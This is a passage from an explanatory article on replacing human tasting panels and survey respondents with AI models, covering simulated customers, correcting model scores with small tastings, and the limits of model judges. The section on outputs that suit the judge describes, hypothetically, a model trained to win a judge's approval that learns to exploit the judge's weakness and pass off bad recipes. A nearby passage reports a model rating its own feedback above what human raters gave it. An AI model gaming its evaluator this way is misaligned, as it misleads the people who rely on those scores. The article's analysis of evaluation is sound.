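Finally, the candidates must include some unusual ones. The beer model predicted that people would keep liking a beer however much ethyl acetate it contained, although large amounts smell of nail polish. It had learned from commercial beers, which rarely contain that much. Developers who want a model to recognise bad recipes therefore need to have people taste some of them.

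Optimisers also search only the options they are given. Vizier found a good amount of cayenne, but the researchers had added cayenne to the ingredient list. For the yogurt, a system built on a language model chose seven ingredients from a database of about 88,000, and the optimiser never tried any others.

Even a well-designed tasting will miss some things. Someone may enjoy a cayenne cookie once but be tired of it by the third packet, and only later purchases would show this.

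### Acting on the result

Feedback is useful only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with feedback that was always correct and complete. They gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact number of words or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, for example that the text was 12 words too long. The model could revise up to eight times.

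Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, but some other large models did much worse, including Qwen3.7 Plus at 69.0%. The quality of the first drafts doesn't explain the differences. When two smaller models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B only 15.8%.

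When models failed, they often returned a draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier conversation so that the model saw only its current draft and the feedback. This changed how often models stopped repeating drafts, but it didn't reliably help them meet the rules.

The strongest models can therefore use exact feedback almost perfectly, at least for rules like these. Tasters' feedback is much less exact. If 31 people rate a cookie 0.4 points below the control on average, their ratings don't show which change to make, such as removing 20 grams of sugar, and another 31 people might have rated the cookie above the control.

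Thomas and colleagues used their simulated recipe tasks to test how models perform under such noise. In one version, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed complete recipes and received only a score for each one. In another, it chose the ingredients and Bayesian optimisation chose the amounts. The table shows how far the recipes were from the target after 30 attempts (lower is better).

| Who chose the amounts | Exact scores | Noisy scores |
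|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.34 | 0.48 |

With noisy scores, Claude stopped improving after its first three recipes, even when the researchers told it how noisy the scores were. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the optimiser when the scores were exact but fell behind when they were noisy. Gemini 4 Argon wasn't significantly worse than the optimiser in either case.

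A language model could in principle run the optimiser itself. Thomas and colleagues let three models execute code and, in some runs, told them that suitable software was installed. None of the models ran Bayesian optimisation, and in 100 of 168 runs they didn't fit any statistical model to their results. For now, developers who want a language model to learn from a tasting panel have to build the optimiser into the system themselves.

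## How much human evaluation a model can replace

A company with 1,000 candidate recipes can't bake and taste them all. A common compromise is to have a model discard most of them and let people choose among the rest. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for new consumer products. Companies would first test their ideas on simulated customers and save human panels for the most promising ones.

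A model can take over much more of some human evaluation jobs than others. A company may need people to screen out weak candidates, rank the good ones, estimate how much people like a product on average, or set the standard for what counts as good.

### Screening

If a screening model lets a bad recipe through, the tasters will reject it. If it discards a good one, nobody finds out.

Suppose 80 of the 800 familiar recipes and 20 of the 200 unusual ones would make excellent cookies. The company can bake 100 recipes, and a model picks them. Its picks include 40 of the excellent familiar recipes but only one of the excellent unusual ones.

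| How the company picks 100 recipes | Excellent familiar recipes | Excellent unusual recipes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| By the model's score | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 80 by score, 20 at random from the unusual ones | about 32 | about 3 | about 35 |

Screening by score finds four times as many excellent cookies as picking at random, but it discards 19 of the 20 excellent unusual recipes, which is worse than chance. Reserving 20 places for unusual recipes means finding about six fewer excellent cookies overall, but more of the excellent unusual ones. It also lets the company estimate how many of those the screening discards, which it couldn't do by tasting only the recipes the model scores highest. Reserving the places is worthwhile if the company wants a new kind of cookie rather than just a reliable one.

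These numbers are invented, but models do seem worse at predicting reactions to new things. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) cite research by Morris and colleagues on simulated opinion surveys. The simulated results were within about 4 percentage points of the real ones on a question pollsters ask often, but 10 to 18 points off on new questions about immigration.

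Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found something similar with digital twins, which are models that answer as a particular person after reading that person's earlier answers to over 500 questions. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one.

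### Ranking products with simulated customers

Maier and colleagues used data from 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans read about ideas for personal care products and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy them. Two of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive. The team gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each person's details, such as age and income, and asked the models to answer as that person.

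When asked for a number, the models usually answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore used a different method:

1. The model writes a short answer in words, for example that it would probably buy the product because the price is reasonable.
2. A second program converts the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program compares those numbers with the ones for five reference statements, which range from very unlikely to buy to very likely.
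4. Each point on the scale gets a probability according to how closely its statement matches the answer.

To see whether the simulated customers ranked the products correctly, Maier and colleagues calculated

attainment = (correlation between simulated and real averages) ÷ (correlation between two halves of the human panel)

The correlation between GPT-4o's averages and people's was 90% of the correlation between the two halves of the panel. If the halves correlated at 0.7, for example, GPT-4o's correlation with people would be 0.63. A statistical model trained on half of the surveys reached only 65%, so GPT-4o was getting useful information from the product descriptions.

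When one test left out the customers' details, Gemini gave nearly every product high ratings, as people had, and matched the average and spread of the real answers almost perfectly. But its attainment fell from 92% to 50%. A simulated panel can therefore produce very realistic answers and still poorly predict which product people prefer.

The 90% may also be too high for other products, because the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys. Nobody in the surveys had used the products, so the results don't show how well a model would predict how people react after trying them.

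*Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) tried the same rating method on people's attitudes to brands. The method gave a more realistic spread of answers than asking for numbers, but the answers were still more positive and less varied than real ones. The study isn't a direct replication because it measured attitudes, not intention to buy.

A model could also rank products correctly for the wrong reasons. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026), 94 Indian women rated three sunscreen ideas and explained their ratings. When models simulated these explanations, they often repeated the sales pitch. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, whereas a model may treat those ingredients as a benefit because the pitch presents them that way. The researchers then used the reasons to predict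 ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. On 30 difficult cases, the predictions were off by 1.3 points with the women's real reasons, 1.8 with no reasons and 2.3 with the model's reasons. A company that followed the model's reasons might improve the wrong part of its product.

Correcting a model's known biases doesn't always improve its rankings. Model judges tend to favour long texts, so developers sometimes adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a collection of summaries where people also gave longer ones higher scores, and the adjustment made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. Developers need human ratings to know whether a preference for length is a mistake.

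### Estimating what people think

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as a number of people. If a company asks n random people a question, the expected squared error of the result is V/n, where V depends on how divided opinion is. If a model's average squared error over many questions is G, the model is worth

r = V / G

respondents. Combining n people with a model worth r gives an estimate as good as one from n + r people, provided the company weights the two correctly.

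Each of the 16 models the study tested was worth between 6 and 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 people on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. A model worth 23 people would nearly double the value of a panel of 30, but would add only about 6% to a panel of 400. These were mostly opinion surveys, so the figures for cookies could be quite different.

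Using more models hardly helped, because they tended to make the same errors. All 16 together were worth 25 people on the older questions. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Asking one model the same question thousands of times doesn't solve this problem. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that too many simulated answers can produce a very narrow margin of error around the wrong number.

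On a set of weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was as useful as asking 31 people. That rose to 38 people when it could see the results of three other questions from the same poll, and to 50 when it could see half of the other results. People's answers to the same question from a few weeks earlier were much more useful, equivalent to asking 286 people. If a company has recently run a tasting of nearly the same cookie, the old results may well be a better guide than a simulation.

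The models' accuracy also varied widely from question to question. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, so Bang and colleagues advise against relying on a model alone for a single important question.

#### Averages without the disagreement

Simulated panels generally reproduce the average opinion better than the range of opinions. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested digital twins of real people on 164 measures. The twins' average answer was off by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly as accurate as asking eight to ten people. But their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the measures, and the correlation between a twin's answers and those of its human counterpart was only 0.20.

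In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in questionnaires about work as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The models used less of the scale than people did, with a standard deviation within each questionnaire of 0.79 compared with 1.19. The best model scored 0.81 on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, compared with 0.82 for a statistical method with no language model and 0.89 for the same employees' real answers.

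Part of the problem is how models give ratings. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), models' ratings had only about a quarter of the variance of ratings from Maier and colleagues' method. However, the models picked the intended rating more often (83–87% of the time, compared with 65–77%), so some of the extra variation in the other method's ratings may have been error.

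A cayenne cookie that half of customers love may be a better product for a food company than one that everyone finds acceptable. A simulated panel whose members disagree too little would make the two look alike.

### Correcting a model with a small tasting

A company can also combine model scores for many recipes with a tasting of only a few. Suppose a model scores 1,000 recipes and gives the untasted ones an average of 7.8 out of 10. People taste a random 50 and give them an average of 6.1, while the model gave the same 50 an average of 7.6. The model's scores were 1.5 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 7.8 − 1.5 = 6.3. This is slightly higher than the tasters' average because the model scored the 50 tasted recipes slightly lower than the rest.

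Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In general,

estimate = average model score for untasted items + average of (human score − model score) for tasted items

A refined version gives the model's scores less weight when they are a poor guide to people's. If the model has scored an unlimited number of items and the weight is ideal, the variance of the estimate is

(σ² / n) · (1 − ρ²)

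where σ² is the variance of the human scores, n is the number of items people have rated, and ρ is the correlation between the human and model scores. Without the model, the variance would be σ²/n. The model's scores account for a share ρ² of the variation, so the human sample only has to average out the rest.

| Correlation with human scores | Variance remaining | What 50 tastings are worth |
|---|---|---|
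| 0.3 | 91% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 98 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 263 |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore as useful as having a third more tastings, and a correlation of 0.7 is as useful as having almost twice as many. Judges often have lower correlations than these. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If the votes split evenly between the two options, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which is as useful as having 16% more human votes.

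The correction works only if the tasted recipes are a random sample of the ones the company wants to assess, and if the tasters resemble its customers. Tigre and Souto distinguish between simulating the wrong customers and simulating the right customers but getting their answers wrong. Changing the mix of simulated customers can fix the first problem but not the second. Correcting the overall average can also worsen estimates for particular groups. In one case Tigre and Souto cite, it increased the error for women by 58.5% while reducing the error for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7%.

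Another problem arises when people's opinions affect whether they take part. If everyone who dislikes garlic avoids a tasting of garlic cookies, the remaining tasters can't show how much the model overrates the cookies. When Tigre and Souto simulated this kind of refusal, the margin of error almost never included the true value, even with a more elaborate correction.

Optimisation makes random sampling harder. Google's cookie program chose each new recipe in light of earlier ratings, so its tasters didn't get a random selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to this kind of sampling, though it ranks language models rather than recipes. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends a simpler first step, using the model's scores to organise the human sample. For example, a company might taste a few recipes from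 each band of scores and add further corrections only if they prove worth the effort.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this kind of correction can save only so much human work when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are good, and let a be the share on which the judge's verdict is right. If

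0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5. Model verdicts can therefore at most halve the number of human verdicts needed, however many of them the developer collects.

The theorem assumes that verdicts are yes or no and that people judge a random sample of outputs. It covers every method that gives the right average in the long run without assuming anything about the judge's errors. Dorner and colleagues first prove that none of these methods can beat the best version of prediction-powered inference.

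To see why a fairly accurate judge can be of so little use, suppose a model writes 100 recipes and 80 are good. Three judges could each be right about 80 of the recipes:

| The judge's 20 mistakes | Correlation with the truth | Extra human verdicts it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 20 good recipes | 0.61 | 60% |
| Rejects 10 good recipes and approves 10 bad ones | 0.375 | 16% |
| Approves all 20 bad recipes | none | 0% |

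The judge in the last row approves everything, so its verdicts contain no information about which recipes are good.

The theorem applies to self-assessment when a model is no better at judging its outputs than at producing good ones. That is plausible for cookie recipes, since judging and writing them take much the same knowledge. The theorem doesn't apply where checking an output is much easier than producing a good one, as with some puzzles and proofs, or where fewer than half of the model's outputs are good.

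A better judge raises the limit. If it makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, it can multiply the value of the human verdicts by at most 2/ε. To reduce human work to a tenth, the judge would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. A company might train such a judge on a large collection of past tastings, but it would need people to do the tasting.

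Dorner and colleagues also consider judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no. For these judges, they prove the same factor of two for prediction-powered inference, but not for every possible method. The theorem still requires human verdicts to be yes or no, so it doesn't cover a panel that rates cookies from 1 to 9, though the formula with 1 − ρ² does.

In their experiments, which used models that are now old, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Choosing more cleverly which outputs humans judged rarely increased the saving. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting outputs into the estimate. Reliable knowledge of those rates would be extra information that the theorem doesn't account for, but a developer would usually have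 to get it from earlier human verdicts.

### Outputs that suit the judge

A judge's agreement with people also depends on the outputs being judged. Dorner and colleagues show this with a judge that marks exam answers by comparing them with its own. A better model loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge would get wrong. They used GPT-4, which answered 84% of the questions correctly, to mark a version of Claude and several hypothetical versions with some of Claude's mistakes corrected. The score fell as they corrected more mistakes.

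Training a model to win a judge's approval can have a similar effect. Suppose a judge approves every recipe topped with sea salt and assesses 90% of the others correctly. In a batch of 100 ordinary recipes, two are bad and topped with sea salt, and the other 98 have none, so the judge agrees with tasters about 88% of the time. A developer then trains the model to win the judge's approval. Soon 80 of every 100 recipes are bad and topped with sea salt, and the judge approves them all. The unchanged judge now agrees with tasters only 18% of the time.

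Picking the highest-scoring draft has a milder version of this problem, because random error probably helped raise the winner's score. If each score is the recipe's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does, and both are normally distributed, scores correlate with quality at about 0.71. That is good for a judge of taste, but on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score comes from error.

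The company can't use old tastings to correct the scores in either case. If the model has learned to add sea salt, the company needs people to taste a random sample of its new recipes, because the judge made different errors on the old ones.

### Setting the standard

Someone has to decide what counts as good before a model can judge it. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) compared the feedback that OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants gave on programming students' answers. One of their five criteria was that feedback shouldn't give away the answer, because they wanted students to try again. A model can apply that rule, but a teacher who would rather explain the answer immediately needs a different one.

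Human raters gave the model's feedback a higher average score, although one of the assistants often wrote the best comments. A school might therefore choose the model for dependable feedback, or try to hire that assistant for the best possible feedback. The model also scored its own feedback higher than the human raters did, so Chen and colleagues would have overestimated its quality without the human ratings.

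A model can suggest criteria or predict which ones people would choose, but a company has to ask people to find out whether the prediction is right. Tigre and Souto say a company should trust a simulated panel only after comparing the panel's answers with human answers to the question it wants to ask. The result holds only for the kind of question, group of customers, model version, prompt and period tested, so the company has to repeat the comparison when it switches to a newer model or starts selling to different people.
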